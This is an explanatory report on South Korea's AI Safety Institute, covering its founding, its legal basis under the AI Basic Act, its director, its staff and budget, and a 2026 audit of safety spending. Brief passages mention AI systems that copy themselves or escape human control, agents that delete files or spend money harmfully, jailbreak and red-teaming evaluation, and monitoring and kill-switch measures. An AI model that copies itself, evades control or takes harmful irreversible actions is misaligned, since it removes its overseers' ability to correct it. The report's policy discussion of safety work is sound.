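Singapore is the most debatable entry. Its institute was a university centre with a new role, and 유 and colleagues did not count it in July 2024. Their entry for Singapore instead describes an AI research institute at the National University of Singapore. Without Singapore, South Korea would be fifth. But it would be hard to justify excluding Singapore's institute for belonging to a university while including South Korea's, which belongs to a research institute outside the ministry.

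A broader definition moves South Korea down the list. Counting the EU's AI Office, which was already open and a member of the network, would make South Korea seventh. France, also a member, had not opened a dedicated institute, but its state computing research institute, Inria, had been a partner of the British institute since February 2024. If the list includes every public body that had taken on this kind of work by November 2024, South Korea was eighth at best.

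## What was the institute set up to do, and with what legal powers?

The science ministry set up Korea AISI to study the risks of advanced AI, test models, advise on policy and help Korean companies deal with safety requirements. It gave the institute no power over those companies. No statute mentioned the institute when it opened. The AI Basic Act now does, but it leaves inspections and fines to the government.

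### The vision and the three goals

In its plan of 18 October 2024, the ministry envisioned the institute as a hub for the Asia-Pacific region. According to Asia Business Daily, the plan had three goals: to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, to advance safety policy and build the systems to carry it out, and to help Korean AI companies make their products safe. The ministry set out four lines of work to meet these goals: defining AI risks and evaluating safety, policy research, partnerships at home and abroad, and research and development to counter risks such as deepfakes.

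The word "hub" has had several meanings. Under the October plan, the institute would represent a region. On opening day, Asia Business Daily described a centre where Korean companies, universities and research institutes would exchange information and work together. On its careers page, the Korea AI Safety Institute describes itself as a hub that runs experiments and brings the latest safety technology to Korea. The work closest to a regional role in the founding accounts is the joint study with Japan and Singapore, in which South Korea was only one of three partners.

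The first two goals would suit almost any AI safety institute, but the third is more unusual. The Korea AI Safety Institute states it more boldly on its website, promising to help Korean AI companies "secure competitiveness and advance into the global market". Kim told reporters at the opening that the institute would make sure Korean companies met no obstacles abroad.

There is a sensible case for helping companies meet foreign rules. A company must satisfy the EU's rules to sell there, and a small developer may not know how to show that its model is safe. A public institute that follows foreign standards can explain how. This help also gives companies a reason to bring their models to the institute, since it cannot require them to. But a poor test result makes a Korean model harder to sell abroad, so the institute could be tempted to test gently or withhold results. There is no sign that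 it has, though the plan as reported has no rule for when testing models conflicts with helping companies export them.

The 2024 goals were about science, policy and companies. People harmed by AI would benefit indirectly, but the ministry did not ask the institute to hear from them. In an interview with ZDNet Korea shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim argued that a state which has decided to become an AI society cannot leave people with new worries and nowhere to discuss them. He wanted a safety system whose effects the public could feel (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

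### Three offices for policy, evaluation and research

The institute's three divisions are now the AI Safety Policy and External Cooperation Office, the AI Safety Evaluation Office and the AI Safety Research Lab.

The policy office has much the longest list of duties. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* sets out five:

- **Policy research.** Staff compare foreign standards and rules, support the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, help draft and review agreements at international AI summits, and publish reports. They also study AI ethics and public understanding of AI.
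- **Consulting.** They advise companies on international evaluations, certification and foreign regulations.
- **Impact assessment.** They try to estimate in advance how AI will affect the economy, society, jobs and the environment.
- **An information system.** They collect and share what is known about the abilities and risks of AI models, about safety incidents and about ways to reduce risk.
- **National security.** They gather information on AI risks, look for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and develop countermeasures.

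This is a lot for one office, and it is broader than the October plan as reported, which mentioned neither jobs nor national security. The information system would be the most useful part to outsiders, but the institute does not describe any duty on companies to report incidents to it. Without such a duty, the office would depend on press reports, foreign partners and whatever companies chose to share.

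The institute describes the evaluation office only in general terms, as checking that AI systems work reliably and with as little risk as possible. Its recruitment criteria give more detail. It looks for people who have benchmarked large language models, which means scoring their answers on standard sets of tasks, and who know how to attack models with jailbreaks and red-teaming. The British testers of May 2024 did similar work. The institute also wants experience from safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare, where engineers have long had to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. This suggests that it wants to borrow methods from older fields, though a job advertisement is evidence only of intent.

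The research lab develops technology to reduce the risks. In principle the offices complement each other, since the evaluators can find a failure, the lab can look for a remedy, and the policy staff can advise the government on whether to require it. The ministry's plans for the San Francisco meeting also spanned the offices' areas of work. It wanted the institute to discuss synthetic content, methods of risk assessment, and the evaluation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on.

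### The three kinds of risk, and why deepfakes came first

Kim sorted the risks of AI into three groups on opening day, according to Asia Business Daily:

| Kind of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical limitations | Malfunctions, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias |
| Loss of control | AI systems that copy themselves, AI weapon systems, superintelligence |
| Human misuse | Harmful information, hacking, deepfakes |

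유 and colleagues had already used the same three-part grouping in July 2024. They classed inaccurate answers and opaque models as technical limits, deepfakes and cyberattacks as misuse, and a superintelligence that develops beyond human control as the third kind. Two of those researchers later joined the institute, so the list may have come from their study, although similar lists were common in the international debate.

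Kim's list is closer to British concerns than President Yoon's summit speech had been. It leaves out the digital divide and includes self-copying systems.

The institute nevertheless started with safety evaluations related to deepfakes. Kim said this was because South Korea had already allocated a budget for deepfake countermeasures in 2025. He did not claim that deepfakes were the most serious of the risks.

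Officials had been interested in the problem since at least the April initiative. When science minister Lee Jong-ho announced the institute in May, he said in remarks carried by Daum that large language models could lead to medical devices, chatbots and deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell the good applications from the bad.

Deepfakes were also a practical choice for an institute without legal powers. Researchers can build and test a detector using existing images, video and audio, without needing a company to hand over its model. To test whether a model might copy itself or help a hacker, they need access to the model, and the most informative tests require some of its safeguards to be switched off. The drawback was that the institute's first funded work would reveal little about loss of control.

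### "Not a regulatory agency"

Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". In his speech at the ceremony, he described this collaboration as helping Korean companies reduce the "risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness". He also talked about preventing the harm that AI might do, but he was plainly trying to reassure the industry.

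The institute could not compel a company to submit a model, answer questions about its training or delay a release, and a company that refused to cooperate broke no law. This matters most before release, when the institute needs the developer's consent to get access to a model. Once a model is on sale, the institute can use it like any other customer, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can download the model and examine it directly.

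Like the British, American and Japanese institutes, the Korean institute had no power to punish companies. The usual argument for this arrangement is that companies share more information with a body that cannot punish them, and it applies in South Korea too.

The Korean institute is only partly separate from the regulator, however, because the science ministry created it, appointed its director and also became responsible for the AI Basic Act. A company that shows the institute a weakness in its model might reasonably wonder whether the ministry will hear of it. ETRI's separate legal status gives some protection. A published rule on what the institute may pass on to the ministry would give more, but the accounts of the founding do not mention one.

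### The consortium

The institute could not require cooperation, so it needed voluntary partners. At its opening, 24 companies, universities and research institutes agreed to form the Republic of Korea AI Safety Consortium for this purpose.

In their memorandum of understanding, the members planned three kinds of joint work: developing AI safety frameworks and testing them in practice, policy research that included South Korea's response to international safety norms, and technical cooperation. A framework would be a set procedure for finding, measuring and reducing a system's risks. Testing one with companies such as Naver, KT and Kakao would show whether it works on a commercial product.

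Kim presented the consortium partly as a way to cope with regulation. He said its members would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. This would help companies without their own safety teams.

The weak point is still access to models, which the reports of the opening do not mention. All 24 consortium members were domestic organisations, so the institute had to deal separately with the American, and increasingly Chinese, frontier developers, as it did when it signed its agreement with OpenAI in June 2026.

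### From no statute to Article 12

The institute had no statutory basis on 27 November 2024, although the committee that heard the ministry's plan in October did, under the special act on promoting information and communications technology. Kim said at the opening that he hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act and that the law would be compatible with the EU's AI Act.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. Lawmakers had introduced the first version in July 2020, long before anyone proposed a safety institute. The Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement of the Act, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), lists the institute alongside the National AI Committee as part of the system for promoting AI. The rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI used in areas such as healthcare, hiring and energy supply, are under a separate heading.

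The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The institute therefore operated for almost 14 months without a statutory basis.

The AI Basic Act gave an existing institute a place in statute, though some English-language summaries get this order wrong. The introduction to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, credits the law with establishing the institute. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* is more accurate, noting that the institute existed before the bill became law.

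### Does the act require an institute?

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list gives the heading of Article 12 as "AI Safety Institute". The article is in the second chapter, beside those on the presidential AI committee and the AI Policy Center, and separate from the duties and penalties for companies.

Article 12 is best read as permitting the minister to run an institute. Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning* reports that the act includes a "legal basis for operating" it, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* refers to a "legal foundation". The Stimson Center uses stronger wording, saying the act calls on the minister to "establish, designate, or operate" the institute. But that phrase also covers the Policy Center and the presidential committee, so it is only a rough guide to Article 12.

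If the article permits the institute but does not require it, a future minister could let it shrink or close without the Assembly repealing anything. The statute would still protect it somewhat, because officials could no longer object to its funding requests on the grounds that it had no legal basis.

The fullest summary of the institute's statutory tasks comes from a cybersecurity company, in Tanium's *What You Need to Know About South Korea's New AI Law*. The article's purpose is to protect "people's lives, physical well-being, and property" from the risks of AI and to maintain trust. To that end the institute is to:

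- define and analyse risks to AI safety
- research the criteria and methods for evaluating safety
- research safety technology and standards

The Stimson Center also lists cooperation among the tasks. These tasks closely follow the October plan, so the Assembly largely confirmed what the ministry had already set up.

The second task is to research how to evaluate models, which is narrower than a mandate to evaluate them. The wording resembles the cautious remit that Japan gave its institute. Asia News Network describes a larger role, in which the institute will oversee assessments of safety and trust.

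ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) supports the narrower reading. The Washington think tank, which generally favours light regulation, urged South Korea to amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate AI systems after their release by testing models in high-impact sectors, monitoring failures and publishing its findings. This implies that ITIF thought the article did not clearly authorise such work.

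Despite the gap, the institute had evaluated seven models by September 2025, before the act was in force. It could do so because a voluntary test needs only the developer's agreement or public access to the model. A clearer mandate would strengthen the institute's claim to funding and its right to publish, but would not by itself oblige a company to cooperate.

### Who can enforce the act?

The act's enforcement powers are outside Article 12. Article 32 places a safety duty on companies, Article 40 provides for investigations, and Article 43 provides for fines. The grounds for a fine include defying a corrective order and refusing a government inspection, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry has said it will wait a year before imposing any fines.

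A company can refuse the institute without penalty, but once the grace period ends, it risks a fine if it refuses the ministry's inspectors. The ministry could presumably ask the institute for technical help with an inspection. Article 39 also allows for delegating authority and entrusting tasks to others, which might give the institute a formal role in enforcement. That would be hard to reconcile with Kim's promise that the institute would not be a regulator.

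### Amendments up to November 2026

The Assembly has amended the act, but Article 12 kept its number and heading in the revision of 20 January 2026. An earlier change, dated 1 October 2025, was probably a consequential edit made by another statute, since MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes the bill the Assembly passed on 30 December as the first amendment.

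The December bill created a legal basis for an "AI institute", which is a different body from the AI Safety Institute. Digital Today lists it with measures to support start-ups, train specialists and encourage public bodies to buy AI products, and MLex calls it a national AI research institute. The articles on research institutes are in the chapter on developing the industry. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that the provisions on public purchasing and on help for people who struggle to use AI took effect on 21 July 2026.

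Lawmakers filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. All were still pending when 안 (2026) surveyed them in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, and none of those described there concerns the institute. The most relevant bill would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law has only general provisions on high-impact AI. If the bill passed, someone would have to examine the models, and Korea AISI would be an obvious candidate.

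In September a subcommittee approved a different amendment, on the management of training data, according to OhmyNews's *"AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다"* (2026).

OhmyNews's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에* (2026) reports that the presidential AI council then decided on 6 November that ministries should consider amending the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and national security will get separate legislation because the Basic Act does not cover them. Any new testing powers for the institute would therefore most likely come through an amendment to Article 12, while its national security work might fall under another law.

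## Who was the first director, and why him?

Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, became the first director of Korea AISI on 12 November 2024, fifteen days before it opened. The science ministry appointed him for three years, until 11 November 2027. It cited his expertise in AI ethics and safety and his international work, but news reports of the appointment give no selection criteria or list of candidates. English-language sources spell his given name in several ways, including Myung-joo.

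### Filling the post

ETRI was considering candidates by June 2024. At his press conference on 27 June, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, named one of them, Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver. Asia Business Daily linked the remark to the pay rules the government had relaxed the day before. The newspaper argued that to hire someone like Ha, a state institute would have to match executive pay at private companies. Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses. The director of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid heads of a state-funded institute, earned half that.

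Ha would have brought experience from one of South Korea's main AI developers. He would also have had a conflict of interest, since the institute might test Naver's models. Bang said only that Ha was a candidate, and none of the reports shows that Ha applied, received an offer or turned one down.

By 18 October the government had begun hiring a director. Asia Business Daily mentions one requirement, expertise in AI, which most plausible applicants would have met. It is unclear whether the ministry advertised the post, who assessed the applicants, or whether Kim was the first choice.

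Bang had spoken as though ETRI would recruit the director, but the ministry appointed Kim. He therefore ran a unit of ETRI as a government appointee, which presumably gave him more standing with foreign officials than an ordinary ETRI manager would have had.

He also arrived after the ministry had settled the institute's goals, divisions and offices, and only eight days before the San Francisco meeting. Unless he had sat on one of the committees that prepared the plan, he had little chance to shape it. He came on secondment and did not have to give up his professorship, so the ministry may not have needed the new pay rules to attract him. The reports do not give his salary.

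### A career in security and digital ethics

Kim earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University, where he graduated top of his undergraduate class, according to ZDNet Korea. He joined Seoul Women's University in 1995 and later held a senior administrative post there. In that post he brought in outside projects worth about 70 billion won, when the university's annual budget was 60 billion. This experience was useful for running a new institute that depended on partners and public money.

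He worked on internet ethics before AI ethics. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* records that he helped establish the Korea Society of Internet Ethics in 2012 and later became its president. From 2016 he served on several advisory bodies on AI and digital society, including the AI Ethics Policy Forum, which he chaired. He also introduced the "Seoul PACT", which the institute calls South Korea's first declaration on AI ethics. Its four principles are publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Since 2019 he has led RAISE, a research centre on AI security and ethics.

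The government also sent him abroad as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body under the OECD in which governments and specialists work on responsible uses of AI. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, gives his title there as "expert manager". Korea AISI also credits him with "significant contributions" to the AI Basic Act, but does not describe them. If this is accurate, the ministry chose someone who had already helped with the law that would later give the institute its statutory basis.

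These accounts of his career do not mention a job at an AI developer or any work on building or testing large language models.

### The ministry's reasons

According to SBS, the ministry expected Kim to use his experience in AI ethics and safety to make the institute a leader in global AI safety research. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* reports that Kim had much the same ambition and also planned to work with Korean companies and universities and with safety institutes abroad. Governments say similar things about most appointments, so these statements are weak evidence of why he was chosen.

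Kim's international experience was a more specific reason for choosing him. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) summarises the ministry's statement as saying that Kim, as a GPAI member, would "spearhead" South Korea's part in international cooperation on AI safety and security. The network's first meeting was only days away, so the ministry needed someone who already knew how such talks worked.

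Kim has since done much of this work. In July 2025 he told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, about a meeting of the International Network in Canada. The members had agreed to keep cooperating on research although their governments' approaches were diverging. They had also discussed changing the network's name after Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, but some members objected and the name stayed.

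### What the choice suggests

The ministry did not say that it preferred an ethics and security academic to someone who had built or tested large models, so any conclusion about its aims is an inference. Kim's appointment fits an institute that would spend much of its time agreeing on standards with foreign counterparts, explaining rules to companies and advising officials, because he had been doing similar work for years. Two of the three goals in the October plan also concerned policy and help for Korean companies. If the ministry had mainly wanted to test the most advanced models, as Britain did, an experienced model builder or evaluator would have been a more obvious choice.

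But the ministry may not have had that choice. Bang's interest in Ha suggests that ETRI, at least, would have welcomed a director from industry. Kim could have been the best person available at a salary the institute could pay, in which case the job market explains his appointment better than policy does.

Calling Kim an ethicist also understates his technical background in information security, which is close to red-teaming, one of the skills the institute recruits for. A director does not have to run the tests personally if the institute can hire people who know how.

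Japan's choice also suggests that a director's background is a poor guide to what a government wants its institute to do. Akiko Murakami came from AI research but took over an institute that mostly wrote guidance. Kim, whose career was less technical, took over an institute with a larger research and testing role.

At most, the appointment suggests that the ministry highly valued a credible public representative. It doesn't show that the ministry thought testing was unimportant.

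### The Sherpa

When he took office, Kim told reporters that the institute would help Korean AI companies trying to compete abroad, like a Sherpa helping climbers up the Himalayas. ZDNet Korea reports that the "S" in AISI stands for "Sherpa", "security" and "standard" as well as "safety".

The Sherpa comparison suits an institute without regulatory powers, because a Sherpa knows the route and carries part of the load, but the climber decides whether to go on and can set off without a guide. It leaves out people who never chose to climb, such as someone whose face appears in a deepfake.

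The institute's website uses the Sherpa comparison more broadly, with the Sherpa finding a safe path so that people can "confidently embrace AI as a reliable partner". This version includes the public, but as users of AI rather than as people whom other users might harm.

### After ten months

On 4 September 2025, ten months into the job, Kim told ZDNet Korea that it felt like ten years. His smartwatch showed that he had recently been sleeping three and a half hours a night. Work needed his approval before it could move to the next stage, and he spent his nights on calls with foreign institutes. He was in his early sixties, had diabetes and often went to hospital. While he was still at the university, a burst blood vessel in his brain had kept him at home for six months.

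Much of the new, short-staffed organisation's work passed through Kim, but he was fairly optimistic. He had spent ten months setting up the organisation and training its researchers, and he thought the work was now manageable.

For the remaining two years, he wanted the institute to develop its own safety technology, evaluation tools and models of risk. He said South Korea had been following the leading countries and he wanted to help it become one of them. He put the United States and Britain ahead in safety evaluation and guessed that South Korea and Singapore were third or fourth in the world. He did not explain how he had ranked them, and he had an obvious interest in ranking South Korea highly.

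Kim's most distinctive project was a "risk map" of about 200 AI risks, which he expected to publish by the end of 2025. MIT already had a catalogue of some 1,800 risk categories, but Kim said the Korean map had a different structure and would help researchers quickly trace the causes of a new risk. He also believed it would be the first of its kind.

By then he was paying more attention to security. He had sent a team to the United States for training on weapons of mass destruction, and had recently appointed two advisers, a chemistry professor from the Korea Military Academy and a biologist from a defence research body. The institute was also studying a "kill switch", a way to stop an AI system in an emergency. He did not plan to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name, as Britain had done with its own.

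A month later Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that the leading safety institutes were turning from hypothetical threats from foundation models to malicious uses of AI. He was describing other institutes as well as his own, but judging by his new advisers, he seemed to be moving the same way. His institute, led by a director from ethics, was therefore taking up some of the national security questions that Britain had started with.

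### Does he still see the job the same way?

Kim was still director on 19 November 2026, when he gave an interview to ZDNet Korea. He still thought the institute should provide evidence and leave companies and the government to decide whether to release a model or limit its features. He also still wanted to help Korean companies abroad. The institute planned to align its methods with those of other countries, and he hoped those countries would accept Korean test results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

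Other parts of his view changed. In 2025 he wanted the institute to build its own evaluation tools and blamed a lack of staff for its limits. In 2026 he said it could not do every safety evaluation itself. Testing whether a model helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted, so he wanted specialist companies to do some of the work and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

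Kim now said that access to models was still a problem. Companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test something, he said, and South Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and through laws or formal rules. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a Sherpa, whom a climber hires by choice. Kim did not say that companies should have to submit their models, but a formal right of access would make the institute more like the regulator he had promised it would not be.

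His idea of whom the institute serves had also widened. The Financial News reported that in a lecture on 9 September 2026 he said the biggest task was to leave the next generation a world at least as good as today's, and that safety was central to it. His examples included biased exam marking, people who become deluded or emotionally dependent after using chatbots, and an experiment in which an AI system came up with 40,000 toxic substances in six hours. Most of these are the concerns of an ethics professor, but the last is close to the dangers the British institute was set up to test for.

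In the November interview he focused on AI agents, which can delete files or spend money without anyone intending harm. He wanted a person to approve any action that would be hard to reverse, a second AI system to monitor the agent, and records that would let investigators find out what went wrong. His concerns had moved beyond the malicious uses he described to Yoo a year earlier. He warned that a task one person gives an agent could harm someone who has never used AI.

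The institute was preparing an online portal where the public could report such cases, which it hoped to open as early as the start of 2027. If it opens then, Kim will have less than a year of his term left. A week before the interview, the institute and the ministry had started a scheme in which 80 people report AI errors and risks for the institute to check. The portal and the scheme cover some of what the original Sherpa comparison left out.

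## How much money and how many people did the institute start with?

Korea AISI opened with eight people, all on loan from ETRI. In 2025, its first full year, it had a budget of 7.6 billion won, about 5.5 million US dollars. By September of that year it had 30 researchers, the total the science ministry had planned, but only 20 of them held regular posts.

### Staff: the plans and the counts

In its plan of 18 October 2024, the ministry expected ten ETRI employees to run the institute at first, along with an unstated number of staff on loan from other organisations. It would then hire about 20 more people. The English text of Asia Business Daily's report puts this hiring "after 2025", but the ministry probably meant from 2025 onwards. By the time the institute opened, the target was 18 people by January and about 30 later.

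The institute opened with fewer people than planned. Asia Business Daily counted eight people from ETRI instead of ten, and mentioned nobody from other organisations except the director, Kim Myuhng-joo, who was on loan from his university. To reach the January target, the institute would have had to more than double its staff in about two months.

The next count comes from Kim's interview with ZDNet Korea on 4 September 2025. The table sets it beside the earlier plans.

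| Date | Planned or actual | Total | Regular researchers | Seconded staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, under the October 2024 plan | Planned | More than 10 | None | 10 from ETRI, plus some from other bodies |
| 27 November 2024 | Actual | 8, not counting the director | None reported | 8 from ETRI |
| January 2025, under the opening-day target | Planned | 18 | Not stated | Not stated |
| From 2025, under the October 2024 plan | Planned | About 30 | About 20 recruits | 10 from ETRI |
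| No date, under the opening-day target | Planned | About 30 | Not stated | Not stated |
| No date, promise at launch as reported in 2025 | Planned | Not stated | More than 30 | Not stated |
| 4 September 2025 | Actual | 30 | 20 | 4 from other bodies |

The last row does not account for six people. They may have been researchers on fixed-term contracts, or ETRI employees whom the institute did not count as seconded because it is part of ETRI.

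It is also unclear whether the institute had its 18 people by January 2025. At the end of that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model, and ZDNet Korea credits the institute with a large part in preparing South Korea's response.

### Did the government keep its promise of 30 staff?

When the institute opened, it aimed to have about 30 staff. Ten months later it had 30 researchers, so it met the target if the target meant total headcount. The mix of 20 regular researchers and ten others also matched the October plan.

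The government did not keep its staffing promise if that promise was about regular posts. According to ZDNet Korea, the authorities agreed at the launch to give the institute "30 plus alpha" regular researchers, meaning 30 and some more. With 20, the institute was at least a third short, and the newspaper says the government broke its word.

These two versions may describe the same plan. The ten people from ETRI already had jobs there, and ETRI is also the legal employer of the institute's own staff. If the ministry meant the ten to stay permanently, it could have counted them and the 20 recruits as 30 regular researchers, and treated anyone on loan from elsewhere as the "alpha". If so, the institute was ten regular researchers short in September 2025, either because it had hired only about half the recruits or because some of the ETRI people had gone back.

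The other possibility is that the ministry always regarded the ten as temporary. In that case it carried out its published plan, and officials told the institute the larger figure separately. ZDNet Korea does not name the officials or cite a document. Its information most likely came from Kim or his staff, who had an interest in getting more posts, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Neither target had a published deadline, so in September 2025 the government could still have claimed that it would fill the remaining posts. Later evidence gives this claim little support, though the only newer count covers just part of the staff. The institute had six technical evaluators in September 2026, according to a lawmaker's figures reported by 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

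Whether staff are permanent or seconded matters because an organisation that lends someone can ask for them back. Kim had spent much of his first ten months training his researchers, and the institute loses the benefit of that training whenever a secondment ends. Secondments help a new body because they are quick to arrange and bring in people who already know a subject. But an institute that expects to build its own evaluation tools over several years would want most of its staff to be permanent.

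### What the shortage held up

Kim told ZDNet Korea that he wanted to write AI safety guidelines for public bodies and create a certification scheme for AI, but had too few people for either. The newspaper also judged the staff too small for the standards work and other tasks the law assigns to the institute.

About ten people worked on the institute's two government research projects. If ZDNet Korea counted them among the 30, about 20 were left for everything else, including policy, evaluation and a research support office.

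More money alone would not have solved this. Kim said that bodies other than the science ministry often offered to pay the institute for research, and that he accepted what he could, but each extra project added to his researchers' workload. The night before the interview, he had gone home at eleven, apologising to the researchers who were still working. An institute that cannot create regular posts for itself may be unable to use the funding it is offered.

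The institute's workload has grown since then. By November 2026 it had tested models from the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models. Kim told 김 that it had also helped assess AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly began using them.

### The budget for 2024 and 2025

ZDNet Korea's figure of 7.6 billion won is for 2025. The newspaper reports of the October plan and the opening give no sum, so the institute's start-up funding in 2024 is unknown.

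The institute probably had no budget line of its own in 2024. The National Assembly votes on each calendar year's budget late in the year before, so it had settled the 2024 budget months before President Yoon announced the institute. The ministry or ETRI would have had to find the money elsewhere. ETRI presumably kept paying the eight employees it lent, and because the institute opened in late November, its 2024 costs may have been little more than those salaries and the offices in Pangyo.

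On opening day, Kim mentioned 2025 funding for work on deepfakes but did not give an amount. The funding was presumably still only in the government's budget proposal, because the Assembly normally votes on the budget in December. It is not clear how the money was divided between the institute and other bodies working on deepfakes.

The 7.6 billion won included both research grants and other funds. This follows from ZDNet Korea's remark that the part of the budget outside research and development would rise in 2026. The newspaper does not give the size of either part or of the increase. A research grant usually pays for a defined project, such as a deepfake detector, so the institute has to use other money to test a newly released model, advise a company on foreign rules or send someone to a meeting of the International Network. An increase in that other money would help the institute's everyday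 work more than another grant of the same size.

The news reports also lack totals for 2026 and 2027. Figures like these would normally be in the ministry's detailed budget documents and ETRI's accounts.

### What 7.6 billion won has to cover

7.6 billion won divided among 30 people is about 253 million won each. That amount has to cover offices, computing, test data, travel and any work the institute commissions from outside, as well as salaries.

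Two assumptions show how far the money might go:

- **The institute pays all 30 people.** If each cost 100 million won a year, including the employer's contributions, salaries would take 3 billion won and leave 4.6 billion for other work. At 200 million won each, which is what Asia Business Daily says British staff could earn, salaries would take 6 billion and leave 1.6 billion.
- **The institute pays only its 20 regular researchers.** The home organisations of the other ten would then go on paying them, and the budget would come to 380 million won per regular researcher. At 100 million won each, salaries would take 2 billion won and leave 5.6 billion.

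The 100 million won figure is an illustration, because the institute's pay is not public. The calculation is also based on a constant staff throughout 2025, but the institute was still hiring, so it probably spent less on salaries than it would have with 30 people all year.

Computing is the cost most likely to change these estimates. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the ministry's 2027 budget set aside 250 billion won for a chatbot service open to the whole population, and an official said this would be enough to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips. If all the money went on chips, each would cost roughly 125 million won a year, and an eight-chip server would cost 1 billion. That is an upper limit, because the money also has to pay for running the service. Even at half that price, renting one server for a year would have taken more than 6 per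 cent of the institute's 2025 budget.

This helps explain why Kim valued the computers he could borrow from ETRI. The institute also seems to have had more to work with than the 7.6 billion won, since other budgets paid for the borrowed computing and possibly the seconded staff.

The costs are also rising. Kim said in November 2026 that testing AI agents takes more computing than scoring a model's answers, because each task is longer and testers have to run it repeatedly. To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, they now have to watch it look for a weakness, get into a system and reach a goal inside a simulated environment. Kim had asked the government to build a test facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could use the institute's equipment and tools without the risk of a failure spreading to other systems. In 2025 he called test datasets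 more important than evaluation tools because the institute has to keep making new ones, which is a recurring expense.

### The National Assembly's audit of October 2026

Every autumn, National Assembly committees question ministries about their work in hearings that English-language reports usually call an audit. At the science ministry's hearing on 6 October 2026, Lee Ju-hee, a member of the ruling Democratic Party, attacked the ministry's spending on AI safety. According to one headline, she asked whether the ministry was only pressing the accelerator on AI (Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026)).

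박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports the ministry's figures for its proposed 2027 AI budget. The ministry wanted to spend 6.149 trillion won on performance and infrastructure, meaning models, computing and data. It proposed 27.4 billion won, or 0.3 per cent of the AI budget, for safety and trust, which includes safety evaluation, red-teaming, deepfake countermeasures, and work on ethics and the effects of AI.

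The 27.4 billion won is not the institute's budget. The institute presumably receives some of the money, since it does all of these kinds of work, but so might other public bodies with a part in AI safety, such as the National Information Society Agency and the Telecommunications Technology Association. A budget the size of the institute's in 2025, 7.6 billion won, would be more than a quarter of the total.

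Lee's main point was that the gap had widened. The ministry spent nothing under the heading of safety and trust in 2023. In 2024, the year the institute opened, the ministry spent 36 won on performance and infrastructure for every won on safety, and the proposal for 2027 raised this to 224. It would increase safety spending by 36 per cent from 2026, and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116 per cent. These growth rates imply about 20 billion won for safety in 2026 and a ratio of roughly 141 to 1.

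Much of the 2027 figure is the 3.85 trillion won the ministry wanted for advanced chips, about 140 times the whole safety budget. Without the chips, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than twice the 2024 ratio.

The ratio is a reasonable guide to the ministry's priorities but a poor measure of what safety work needs. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so nobody would expect the two budgets to grow at the same rate. A comparison with spending on chips also can't show whether 27.4 billion won is enough for the tasks the government has given the institute and the other bodies, which is the more useful question. Kim's list of work he could not take on is better evidence of a shortage.

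The total for safety also depends on which projects are counted. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* found that only two of the whole government's 533 AI projects for 2026 directly addressed possible harms. Both belonged to the Korea Media and Communications Commission, and together they had about 1.4 billion won. An official at the science ministry said the government's proposal for 2027 included a project on measures against the harms of AI, and more if projects on safety and reliability were counted. The newspaper's count is too narrow to measure safety spending, since it appears to leave out Korea AISI.

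One of the two projects is a platform for reporting AI risks and harms. Korea AISI plans a portal with much the same purpose, so some of the little money available may go to duplicate services.

### Did the final budget or the promised plan add staff?

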